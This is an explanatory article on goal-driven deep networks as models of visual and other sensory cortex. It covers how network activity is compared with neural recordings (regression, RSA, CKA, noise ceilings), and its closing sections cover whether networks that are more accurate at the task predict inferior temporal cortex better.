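# Goal-driven deep neural networks as models of sensory and motor cortex: what the method can and cannot establish

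## What does it mean to model the brain with a network trained on a task?

Goal-driven modelling is a method in computational neuroscience for building models of brain areas. Researchers train an artificial neural network on a task that an animal also has to solve, such as recognising the object in a photograph. After training, they measure how well the activity inside the network predicts recordings from the animal's brain, which were not used in the training. Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo established the method in the visual cortex of monkeys in the mid-2010s, and other groups have since applied it to hearing, touch, limb position and movement. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) describes networks of this kind as "currently the most quantitatively accurate framework for understanding brain function". Much of the argument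 about the method concerns whether predicting brain activity accurately amounts to understanding it.

Such a network is made of units, and "neuron" here always means the biological cell. Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, gives the standard definition of a unit. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f, giving the output y = f(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ). The output represents a neuron's firing rate. The definition leaves out the timing of individual electrical pulses, the computation inside a neuron's branches and the differences between cell types. Training changes the weights. In a goal-driven network, the weights are trained on a task rather than fitted to brain data.

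### The ventral stream and what instruments record from it

Anatomists divide the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) distinguishes visual areas by their pattern of connections, their distinctive anatomical structure, and whether each contains its own map of the visual field. V1, V2 and V4 each contain such a map. Inferior temporal cortex (IT) fits these criteria badly because it has a crude map towards the back and no reported map further forward. The review leaves open whether IT is one area or several.

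These areas form the ventral stream, the chain that supports object recognition in primates. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to V1, then to V2, V4 and IT. Each area first responds about 10 milliseconds after the area before it. Roughly 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye, activity across much of IT already differs from one image to another. Damage near the start of the stream causes blindness in part of the visual field. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, though the size of the deficit depends on the test.

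Most of the evidence from monkeys comes from electrodes. A microelectrode picks up the spikes (the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal) of single neurons next to its tip, the pooled spiking of cells within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower voltage changes from tissue up to 3 millimetres away (Logothetis, 2012, *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*). Experimenters usually count spikes in a short window after an image appears. The count varies between repeats of the same image, so they average over repeats.

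Evidence from humans comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Its smallest unit of measurement is the voxel, a block of tissue. Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, put the typical voxel at 2 to 4 millimetres a side and the density of cortex at about 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a 3-millimetre voxel would contain about 1.35 million neurons. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* uses a density about a third as high, which would still put more than 400,000 neurons in a voxel of that size.

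An average over so many cells still carries information about them. Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer (2022), in *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, describe work in which the fMRI signal in human V1 rose with image contrast in proportion to the firing rates of neurons in monkey V1. But the average can also mislead. Logothetis reports strong blood responses where spiking was absent, and *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* reports that within a 1.5-cubic-millimetre patch of macaque cortex, some neurons fired more when the local fMRI signal rose while others intermixed with them fired less. A network that predicts voxels therefore predicts a pooled quantity, and some modellers include this pooling in the comparison. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats the object-recognition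 network AlexNet as if it were a brain and computes each simulated voxel as a distance-weighted average of nearby units.

### Untangling

One object can produce endlessly many images on the retina as its position, distance, angle, lighting and background change. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe geometrically why this makes the object hard to recognize. About a million cells carry signals out of the eye. If each cell's firing rate is one axis of a space, a single glimpse of a face is one point in that million-dimensional space. As the face turns, the point moves, and all the views of that face make up a curved surface. A second face has its own surface, and at the retina the two are folded around each other like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, so no flat plane can separate them.

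The flat plane matters because a single neuron could implement it, by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and firing when the sum passes a threshold. The crumpled sheets never cross, so the retina holds the information about which face is present, but in a format that a simple readout cannot use. On this account, the ventral stream changes the format in stages until a flat plane can separate the sheets.

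DiCarlo and Cox support this with an experiment that applied a linear classifier, a program that draws such a plane, to the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons. The classifier accurately identified an object's category despite changes in position and size, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, though this contrast depends partly on how good the simulation was. Untangling can also preserve information other than identity. IT neurons tolerate only limited shifts in position, and DiCarlo and Cox argue that this is useful because the population's activity can then indicate where an object is as well as what it is.

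### Inside a convolutional layer

Kriegeskorte shows that a stack of purely linear units, however deep, is equivalent to a single linear layer, so it cannot untangle anything. Convolutional networks, which dominated the early goal-driven work, get their nonlinearity from layers that repeat four simple operations.

1. Filter. The layer takes a small patch of the image, say 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies each pixel by the matching entry in a template of the same size, and adds up the products. A template with positive numbers on the left and negative numbers on the right gives a large result where a bright region borders a dark one.
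2. Threshold. Results below a cut-off become zero.
3. Pool. The layer takes the maximum or the mean over neighbouring positions, so an edge that moves by a pixel or two still produces much the same output.
4. Normalise. The layer divides each output by a measure of the activity around it, which keeps values in a standard range when, for instance, the contrast of the image goes up.

The order varies between networks. The design derives from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on V1 around 1960. Their "simple cells" respond when several inputs line up into an edge, and their "complex cells" respond to that edge at any of several positions. DiCarlo and colleagues describe these operations as something like a logical AND and a logical OR, respectively.

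A convolutional layer applies the same templates at every position in the image. The brain almost certainly has no central store of templates to share. The usual defence of convolution is that the visual world has similar statistics everywhere, so neurons learning separately at different positions should end up with similar templates, at least near the centre of gaze. A layer's output keeps the spatial arrangement of its input, so the next layer can treat it as a new image. Units in later layers therefore respond to larger parts of the original image, as neurons do further along the ventral stream.

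All this describes a family of models. To specify one model, we still have to fix the number of layers, the size of the templates and the numbers inside the templates, of which a modern network has far more than 100,000. Kriegeskorte points out that a network with enough nonlinear units between input and output can approximate any continuous function, so the fact that some network could imitate a cortical area is no evidence about how the area works.

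### Earlier ways of choosing the weights

The oldest approach was to design models by hand. Neurons in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation and width, and a Gabor filter, a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its borders, imitates this well. Banks of Gabor filters were successful in predicting V1 responses. HMAX, a family of deeper models from the late 1990s onwards, alternated AND-like and OR-like layers with settings that roughly matched known biology. HMAX reproduced some general properties of IT neurons, such as how far they tolerate changes in position and size, but failed to match the pattern of IT activity across large sets of images. Designing such models by hand is difficult because nobody knows what template to specify for a neuron in V4 or IT. DiCarlo and colleagues show an IT neuron that responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images,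 and the images it responded to had no obvious feature in common.

Efficient coding derived filters from a principle instead of designing them by hand. Horace Barlow, Bruno Olshausen and others looked for filters that keep as few units as possible active for each image while still allowing it to be reconstructed. Applied to photographs of natural scenes, this procedure produces Gabor-like filters without having them built in, so it explains V1 as well as describing it. Attempts to extend it beyond one layer did not produce effective deep networks. One likely reason is that the principle concerns only the economy of the code, not which objects an animal needs to tell apart.

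In direct fitting, the modeller records a neuron's responses to many stimuli and adjusts the network until it reproduces them, without relying on any principle. This worked for shallow models of the first cortical areas for vision, hearing and touch. Deeper networks need far more data, and experiments at the time could record responses to perhaps 1,000 images with single electrodes or fMRI, or around 10,000 with electrode arrays. Networks fitted to V4 and IT matched responses to the training images but predicted little about responses to new ones. In 2012 DiCarlo and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the models were wrong in principle or only lacked data. The later success of goal-driven networks, many of them built from the same kinds of operation, suggests that the shortage of data was a large part of the problem.

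### The goal-driven recipe

Goal-driven modelling gets round the shortage of neural data by taking its constraints from a task. Millions of labelled photographs are much easier to collect than neural responses to millions of photographs. *Measuring and modeling the motor system with machine learning* (2021) draws the same contrast between "data-driven" models, which learn from neural recordings, and "task-driven" models, which can work with small neural datasets. Yamins and DiCarlo's procedure has five steps.

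1. Choose a class of architectures that reflects what anatomists know about the brain system. For the ventral stream this means a chain of layers with local, repeated operations.
2. Choose a task that the system plausibly exists to support. For IT the usual choice has been to name the category of an object despite large changes in its appearance.
3. Train the network on the task. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Choices that come in whole steps, such as the number of layers, need a separate search.
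4. Freeze the network, so that nothing inside it can change any more.
5. Show the frozen network the same stimuli that the animal saw, and compare its units with the recorded neurons, layer by layer and area by area.

The comparison in step 5 usually does fit a regression to neural data, predicting each neuron's response from a weighted sum of units, but the layers themselves stay fixed. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (2019) stresses that training in this approach optimises only categorisation performance, which is why a good match is interesting. The early tests on IT also used synthetic scenes with objects from categories that the network had not seen in training.

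The method compares the brain with the finished network, so the training process can be quite unlike development. The method does not depend on the brain learning by backpropagation. Few neuroscientists think that cortex carries out that algorithm exactly, and no animal receives millions of labels.

Yamins and DiCarlo also proposed three minimum criteria for a model of a sensory system, and *Measuring and modeling the motor system with machine learning* lists the same three properties as advantages of deep networks. The model must accept any stimulus of the relevant kind, so a theory that covers only striped patterns fails. Its parts must correspond to identifiable parts of the brain, so a network that predicts IT but has no intermediate stages resembling V1 or V4 also fails. And it must predict the responses of individual neurons to each stimulus. Neuroscientists call a model that predicts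 recorded neurons' responses to any stimulus an encoding model. The criteria can conflict, because requiring every part to correspond to a known cell type or circuit may rule out every model that can process a photograph.

Modelling the brain with a trained network relies on the assumption that a hard enough task has few workable solutions, so the brain's solution is probably among those that training finds. The task has to be hard because an easy one could have many unrelated solutions. Even then, the procedure doesn't guarantee that the network will resemble the brain. *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* questions whether training on categorisation singles out one representation at all.

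### Prediction, representation and mechanism

When a goal-driven network scores well against neural recordings, its authors may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network predicts the neurons, meaning that some weighted combination of its units matches their responses to stimuli not used to fit the weights. This is useful even if no stronger claim is true, for example for choosing which images to show in the next experiment. The network and the brain can still differ greatly, because the regression can pick out the few combinations of units that help and ignore the rest of the network.

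A stronger claim is that the network shares the neurons' representation, meaning the whole population's pattern of activity across a set of stimuli. If IT responds nearly the same way to two faces but very differently to a face and a chair, the network should too, and it should not make many distinctions that IT lacks. The set of stimuli limits the conclusion, because two systems can agree on every image in an experiment and still disagree on others.

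The strongest claim is that the network shares the brain's mechanism, meaning the internal steps that turn inputs into outputs and how those steps are causally organised. Two computer programs can alphabetize the same list of names through different sequences of operations, and an observer who saw only the lists before and after could not tell the programs apart. The observer would have to look at the intermediate steps, or interfere with one and see what changes. The claim must also specify a level of detail. DiCarlo and colleagues observe that a mechanism at one level, such as the spiking code in IT, is itself something to explain at the level below, in terms of connections between neurons. A feedforward network might pass through the same stages as the ventral stream in the first 100 milliseconds and still have no counterpart to the cortex's massive feedback connections.

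## How is a network's activity compared with recordings?

A frozen network yields a table of numbers with one row per image and one column per unit. Recordings from an animal looking at the same images yield a second table, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The columns don't correspond, because training doesn't tie units to particular neurons, and a layer can have tens of thousands of units where the electrodes reached one or two hundred neurons. Modellers can fit a formula that predicts each neuron's responses from the units' activity, or they can leave the columns unmatched and check whether images that produce similar rows in one table also do so in the other.

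### Predicting neurons from units

Linear predictivity measures how well a fitted formula works. For each neuron, the modeller looks for a constant b and a set of weights wᵢ so that

ŷ(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

comes as close as possible to the neuron's recorded response y(x) over a training set of images. Here uᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i when the network sees image x. The modeller then uses the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to other images.

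The formula is only a weighted sum of the network's units, so all the nonlinear processing of the image must happen in the units themselves. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that this makes a good fit hard to get by accident, because weighted sums of one arbitrary set of highly nonlinear functions would almost never match another such set. They also note that untrained networks with good architectures often predict neural responses substantially better than chance. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a fairer baseline than zero.

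*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the procedure into a public benchmark. Its IT and V4 data come from electrode arrays in two macaques, with 168 recording sites in IT and 88 in V4. The monkeys saw 2,560 greyscale images of 64 objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and planes. Each image showed one object pasted onto a natural background at a random position, size and pose. The monkeys saw each image about 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time, mixed in with the others. A site's response to an image is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

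Researchers who show a network the same images a monkey saw must choose how many degrees of visual field the network's input represents, because a network doesn't sit at a fixed distance from a screen. The benchmark images covered about 8 degrees of the monkey's visual field. Djambazovska (2023), in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, varied the assumed field of view and found that networks matched IT best at 7 to 11 degrees. Published comparisons use widely different angles, so some differences between scores may not reflect differences between the networks.

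### Why the fit needs restraint

Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the training images, fails when there are more units than images. With 2,000 training images and 10,000 units, there are more unknown weights than equations, so some set of weights will generally reproduce every recorded response exactly, including the noise. Least squares could fit a column of random numbers just as well, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the model, and the fitted weights usually predict responses to new images poorly.

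Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It minimises

Σₓ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

where λ sets the price. At λ = 0 this is least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, and a unit gets a large weight only if it reduces the error by enough to pay for it. Modellers choose λ by testing on data left out of the fit. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tried 19 values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹.

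Partial least squares predicts a neuron's response from a few combinations of the network's units, called components. To build the first component, the algorithm weights each unit in proportion to how strongly it covaries with the neuron across the training images, then adds the weighted units together. It removes what that component accounts for and builds the next one from the remainder. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the components, so it is still a weighted sum of units, but it is much less able to fit noise than one whose weights are unrestricted.

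Brain-Score uses partial least squares regression with 25 components. Before the regression, Schrimpf and colleagues reduce each layer to the 1,000 combinations of units that vary most over 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by category. This reduction (principal components analysis) does not use the neural recordings, whereas partial least squares finds combinations that vary along with the neurons' responses. Schrimpf and colleagues say they did this because standard regression was slow with so many units and not robust enough.

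### From predictions to a Brain-Score

For each recording site, the benchmark computes the Pearson correlation r between the predicted and measured responses to the held-out images:

r = Σ (y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √( Σ (y − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷ − m)² )

where ȳ is the mean measured response and m is the mean prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues take the median of r over the sites, because the values are not normally distributed. They repeat the procedure with several divisions of the images into training and test sets and average the medians:

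IT score = mean over divisions of ( median over sites of r )

The overall Brain-Score in the 2018 version is the plain average of the IT score, a V4 score computed in the same way, and a behavioural score for whether the same images are difficult for the network and for people. The benchmark has since added dozens of other measurements.

The data are split into training and test sets by image. Because there are 40 images of each object, a test image usually shows an object that also appears in the training set, in a different pose and against a different background. A high score is therefore good evidence that the fit generalizes to new views, but weaker evidence that it generalizes to new kinds of object.

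Some studies report explained variance, R², instead of the correlation, r. R² is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the responses. When a prediction has the right mean and scale, R² equals r², so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to explaining 49% of the variance. Otherwise R² is lower. For example, a prediction that is always twice the true response has a correlation of 1, but its R² can be very low or even negative. Readers comparing scores across papers need to check which measure each one uses, since the same network scores a good deal higher on r.

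### The noise ceiling

No model of the stimulus can predict the part of a neuron's response that changes randomly from one repeat to the next. The noise ceiling is the best score possible given that variability. Suppose the part of the response that depends on the image has variance S, the noise on a single presentation has variance N, and the experimenter averages over n presentations. Then the highest possible correlation is

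√( S / (S + N/n) )

and the highest possible R² is the same expression without the square root. If N is four times S, four presentations give a ceiling of 0.71 on the correlation, and fifty give 0.96. To correct a score for noise, modellers usually divide it by the ceiling.

S and N can't be observed directly, so the ceiling has to be estimated. Schrimpf and colleagues split the repeats of each image into two halves and compute the correlation ρ between them. An average over half the repeats is noisier than an average over all of them, so they apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which gives the reliability of the full average. This reliability is the ceiling for R², and its square root is the ceiling for a correlation. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers often omit the square root. If the corrected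 reliability is 0.81, for example, the true ceiling on the correlation is 0.9. A perfect model would score 0.9, and dividing by 0.81 instead of 0.9 would put its score at 111% of the maximum.

Maier and colleagues examined five common estimators of the ceiling. They derived formulas for four of them and tested all five on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known, and on human fMRI and EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp). An estimator's accuracy depends mostly on whether the brain's underlying response to an image is the same on every repeat. If it is, the split-half method works well, and so does a simpler method that estimates the noise directly from the variance across repeats. Both can come out too high when the signal is weak and the stimuli are few. If the response changes because the repeats come from different sessions or different people, both methods underestimate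 the ceiling. That error shrinks in proportion to the number of repeats.

The errors in estimating the ceiling are harder to remove when each "repeat" is a different person watching the same film and the model has to predict each person separately. A common estimate correlates one person's responses with the average of everyone else's. Because people differ, it stays below the true ceiling no matter how many take part. Some researchers include the person in the average and treat the result as an upper bound, but in the simulations with differing subjects it fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more subjects. The language version of Brain-Score introduced another method in 2021, which uses regression to predict one person's responses from the others' and extrapolates to infinitely many people. Its estimate was also too low, and Maier and colleagues suggest this may be why models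 so often appear to exceed their ceilings.

Too low a ceiling inflates the corrected score and makes a field seem closer to its goal than it is. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the raw score divided by the bound. For a raw correlation of 0.5 and a bound of 0.8, the reported range would be 0.50 to 0.63. The IT benchmark should be among the safer cases, since it averages responses from the same two monkeys over about 50 presentations. But their study tested no recordings from electrodes inside the brain, so this expectation is based only on the formulas.

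### Comparing pairs of images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. For every pair of images i and j, it measures how different the population's responses are, usually as

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the list of all units' responses to image i and the correlation runs across units. The 2,560 images of the IT benchmark would give about 3.3 million pairs. The modeller builds one such table D from the network and another from the neurons, and the RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. Even this leaves room for variation. Höfling and colleagues use a Pearson correlation for the last step, while Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, use Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the entries.

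Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of images. The modeller first subtracts each unit's average over the images. For every pair of images, Kᵢⱼ is then the sum over units of the response to i times the response to j, and Lᵢⱼ is the same thing computed from the neurons. The score is

CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

with the sums running over all i and j. It is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that RSA and CKA are more closely related than most researchers realise. The algebra shows why: the squared distance between the responses to two images is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so a table of squared distances and a table of K hold nearly the same information.

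CKA is hard to estimate accurately from datasets of the size neuroscientists usually have. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when units far outnumber images, the standard formula gives high scores even to pairs of random tables. With enough random units, every image ends up about equally far from every other, so any two random populations get a high score. Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect and makes scores too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal. Their CKA should be 1 on average, but the usual estimates fell well short. With a corrected estimator, the similarity between different animals was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. A network with a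 CKA of 0.3 to IT might therefore be a poor match or about as good as another monkey, depending on the estimator.

### A worked example

In an example with four images, a network layer has two units, and one neuron's firing rate is exactly 10 + 6 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2).

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 16 |
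| D | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Least squares finds weights of 6 and 2, which predict the neuron's responses perfectly. Doubling the output of unit 1, to 0, 0, 2, 2, halves its weight to 3 and leaves the prediction unchanged. If the layer instead contains four identical copies of the original unit 1, a weight of 1.5 on each gives the same prediction.

For RSA, this example uses the squared distance between responses, because a correlation across two units can only be 1 or −1. For the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the neuron's squared distances are 4, 36, 64, 16, 36 and 4. The original layer's are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their correlation with the neuron's distances is 0.44. Doubling unit 1's responses changes the layer's distances to 1, 4, 5, 5, 4 and 1 and raises the correlation to 0.75. Replacing unit 1 with four identical copies gives the same distances as doubling its responses.

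For the original layer, the CKA numerator is 6² + 2² = 40 and the denominator is √2 × 40, so the score is 0.71. Doubling unit 1 raises the numerator to 12² + 2² = 148 and the denominator to √17 × 40, so the score rises to 0.90.

| Layer | Least squares | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | perfect | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Unit 1 doubled, or four copies of it | perfect | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Unit 2 doubled, or four copies of it | perfect | −0.14 | 0.32 |

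All the layers in the table carry the same information about the images, and a weighted sum of any layer's activity can recover the neuron's response. The layers differ in how much of their activity represents the feature that this neuron mostly follows. That proportion affects RSA and CKA scores but not the least-squares fit.

The regressions that modellers use constrain the fit, which brings back some of the dependence on scale that plain least squares removes. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, the fitted contribution of unit 1 in the original layer is 3, while its true contribution is 6. Doubling the unit's activity halves the weight needed for the same contribution, which reduces the penalty, and the fitted value rises to 4.8. Partial least squares also favours units whose activity varies strongly.

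### What counts as the same

Under an unconstrained regression, a layer matches a set of neurons perfectly if each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of the layer's units. Stretching, duplicating or mixing the units does not affect the match as long as no information is lost. Anything else the layer contains does not affect it either, because the regression can give it zero weight. Some stricter tests detect this extra content by also predicting the units from the neurons.

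Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a perfect score only when the two populations arrange the images in the same way, apart from a rotation, a shift and one overall change of scale. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) based on Euclidean distances ignores the same differences. RSA based on correlations differs slightly, because a rotation can change its result but doubling the whole population's response to a single image does not. A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of several, so a network and a set of recorded neurons can have a CKA of 1 even if no unit behaves like any one neuron.

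Researchers disagree about whether a network should have to match the proportions of features in a brain region. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* holds that a good model of a region should have the same distribution of features. It therefore uses RSA without any fitting, because reweighting the features would let a network with the wrong distribution do well. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), fitting the networks' features to human IT improved the match by 124%, which suggests that training produced many of the right features in the wrong proportions. By contrast, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that a good mechanistic model should predict the firing rates of neurons, and that RSA only compares summary statistics of those rates.

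Another reason to be wary of the proportions is that they can change without affecting what a network computes. In a network of simple thresholded units without normalisation, doubling a unit's output and halving all its outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly the same but can change its RSA and CKA scores, as in the example. In a brain, however, the number of neurons devoted to a feature is a physical fact. Those neurons take up space and use energy, and a model that gets their number wrong has missed something about the area.

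### How far the measures agree

Different measures rank the same models inconsistently, according to Höfling and colleagues, who cite Soni and colleagues (2024) and *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024). The choice of measure may also affect the direction of a trend. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* recounts that Brain-Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy before levelling off, while a study using RSA found that more complex networks matched human brain activity less well. Those results also came from different species and recordings, so the measure is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

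Höfling and colleagues removed that ambiguity by applying ridge regression and RSA to the same 47 networks and the same fMRI data, from ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks that learn without labels, ranked highest on both measures. But the measures differed in how much they left to explain. By regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. RSA showed no such saturation. Because people's brains differ, matching another brain's predictions is a lower standard than reaching the noise ceiling, so even the regression result doesn't mean that the networks captured everything predictable in the data.

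Bo and colleagues measured the disagreement more systematically, though they compared networks with each other and used no brain data. They computed the similarity of every pair of 19 vision networks, using each measure in turn and 20 sets of images. The resulting tables of similarities correlated with each other at 0.58 on average. Comparisons of the networks' behaviour, such as which images they misclassify, agreed much better, at 0.85. Measures built on pairs of images clustered together, and those that map individual units, such as linear predictivity, formed a separate cluster.

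Linear predictivity was also poor at telling trained networks from untrained ones, partly because trained networks can predict the activity of untrained ones very well. Bo and colleagues measured the separation as d′, the gap between two groups relative to their spread. It averaged 0.55 for linear predictivity and reached 3.73 for the best measure, Procrustes distance, which rotates one population onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch. Linear predictivity also correlated weakly with similarity of behaviour, at 0.30, compared with 0.53 for RSA and 0.66 for CKA.

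These figures are evidence against using linear predictivity to judge whether two systems work alike, but they don't transfer directly to brain benchmarks. Bo and colleagues averaged the regression scores from both directions, whereas Brain-Score uses only the regression from units to neurons. They also read behaviour out of each network with a linear classifier, and they acknowledge that a different readout could change the results. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough, and they prove a version of this for networks with no redundant units. Most of the networks that Bo and colleagues compared were trained on ImageNet and the measures still diverged, but networks of that size probably have too many redundant units for the theorem to apply.

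## Do networks that do the task better predict visual cortex better?

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared thousands of networks and found that those that categorised objects more accurately also predicted IT neurons more accurately. Later studies found that the relationship weakens among accurate networks, and one found that it reverses, so an advance in computer vision is not necessarily an advance in modelling IT.

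### The 2014 experiment

The monkeys saw 5,760 images, 2,560 of which Brain-Score later used. Each image showed an object from one of the eight categories on a randomly chosen background, so the background gave no clue to what the object was. The object's position, size and orientation stayed fixed in the easiest images, but in the hardest it could appear anywhere in the frame, at very different sizes and at any angle. Electrode arrays in two macaques recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

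A linear classifier reading the IT sites did about as well as human volunteers at every level of difficulty. One reading the V4 sites did about as well as the volunteers on the easy images but much worse on the hard ones. A network that succeeds on the hard images therefore has information in its output that IT has and V4 lacks, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read.

Yamins and colleagues then searched a family of convolutional networks with one to three layers. Fifty-seven settings defined each network, including the number of layers, the size of the filters, the thresholds and the type of pooling. They selected three groups of networks, each in a different way, and within each group correlated the networks' accuracy on the eight-way task with the variance they explained in IT.

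| How the networks were chosen | Networks | Correlation between accuracy and IT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,016 | 0.55 |
| For accuracy on the task | 2,043 | 0.78 |
| For predicting IT | 1,876 | 0.80 |

The best networks from the accuracy search predicted IT as well as the best from the search that used the IT recordings. However, choosing networks for their fit to IT did not produce the most accurate ones. No single setting, such as the size of the image region that a top-layer unit receives input from, correlated with IT prediction nearly as well as accuracy did.

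The filters in these networks had random, untrained weights. The search adjusted only the range those weights came from and the networks' other settings. So the evidence that launched goal-driven modelling came largely from choosing architectures by task performance, whereas most later work fixes the architecture and trains the weights.

Three layers were too few for the hardest images, so the team built a larger model using a search procedure called hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), and named the model after it. The procedure adds networks one group at a time, each chosen to help with the images that the existing ones get wrong, and combines them into a deeper network. The HMO model had four layers and 1,250 outputs. It matched the accuracy of the IT sites on the hard test images, even though the team had chosen it using different objects, categories and backgrounds.

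Yamins and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 ± 0.15 between accuracy and IT prediction, the best-known number from the paper. It covers the successive stages of the HMO search, earlier models and simple controls, down to raw pixels. A set that runs from raw pixels to human-level accuracy will show a strong correlation even if small differences in accuracy near the top mean little. For an arbitrary network, a more cautious guide is the correlation of 0.55 among randomly chosen networks, where accuracy accounts for about 30% of the variation in IT prediction.

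HMO's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site (a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.70), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Each layer predicted IT better than the layer before it. For V4, however, the third of the four layers was the best predictor, explaining 51.7%, against 34.1% for the best control, a model of V2. The procedure had selected HMO only for the accuracy of its output, not for a match between its middle layers and an intermediate visual area such as V4.

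### What the controls ruled out

IT neurons carry a lot of information about category, so perhaps any model that categorises well will predict their responses. Yamins and colleagues tested this with an ideal observer, a hypothetical model that is given the correct category of every image and no other information. Its best prediction for a recording site is the site's average response to each category, with one firing rate for all faces and another for all chairs. The ideal observer categorises perfectly, so it should have predicted IT better than any network if accuracy were all that mattered.

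A model given only the objects' category labels predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than HMO, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4. IT sites respond differently to two chairs, or to the same chair from two angles, and category labels cannot capture those differences. HMO captures some of them because it computes its output from the image through a series of local filters, so the output retains some information about pose, size and position. The correlation between accuracy and IT prediction therefore holds within a family of architectures, and it can fail for a system that categorizes objects accurately by a different method.

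A roughly brain-like architecture was also not enough to predict IT well without good task performance. The top units of HMAX, the older hand-designed model of the ventral stream, have receptive fields about as large as those of IT neurons, and the team trained the model on the test images themselves to give it the best chance. It still categorised the hard images less accurately than the V4 sites did, and it predicted IT no better than the V2 model did.

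The fit also generalised. The team fitted the weights using half of the objects in each category, then checked whether the predicted IT population arranged the other objects as the real one did. In a harder test, they held out half of the categories altogether. The match held in both tests, which partly answers the concern that a model could do well on a 64-object benchmark by learning those particular objects.

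### Layers and areas

The V4 result suggested that a network's layers might correspond to areas along the whole ventral stream. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, looked for this correspondence in fMRI recordings from one person who viewed 1,870 photographs. They used an eight-layer network trained on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images. For each voxel, they fitted a ridge regression from each layer and assigned the voxel to the layer that best predicted its response.

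| Area | Average best layer (of 8) | Correlation with held-out responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The lateral occipital complex (LOC) is a region of the human brain that responds to objects. The theory predicts this order, but only 13% of the 25,915 voxels were predictable enough to include, and the predictions got worse further along the stream. Güçlü and van Gerven attribute much of that decline to noisier voxels and lower activity in the later layers.

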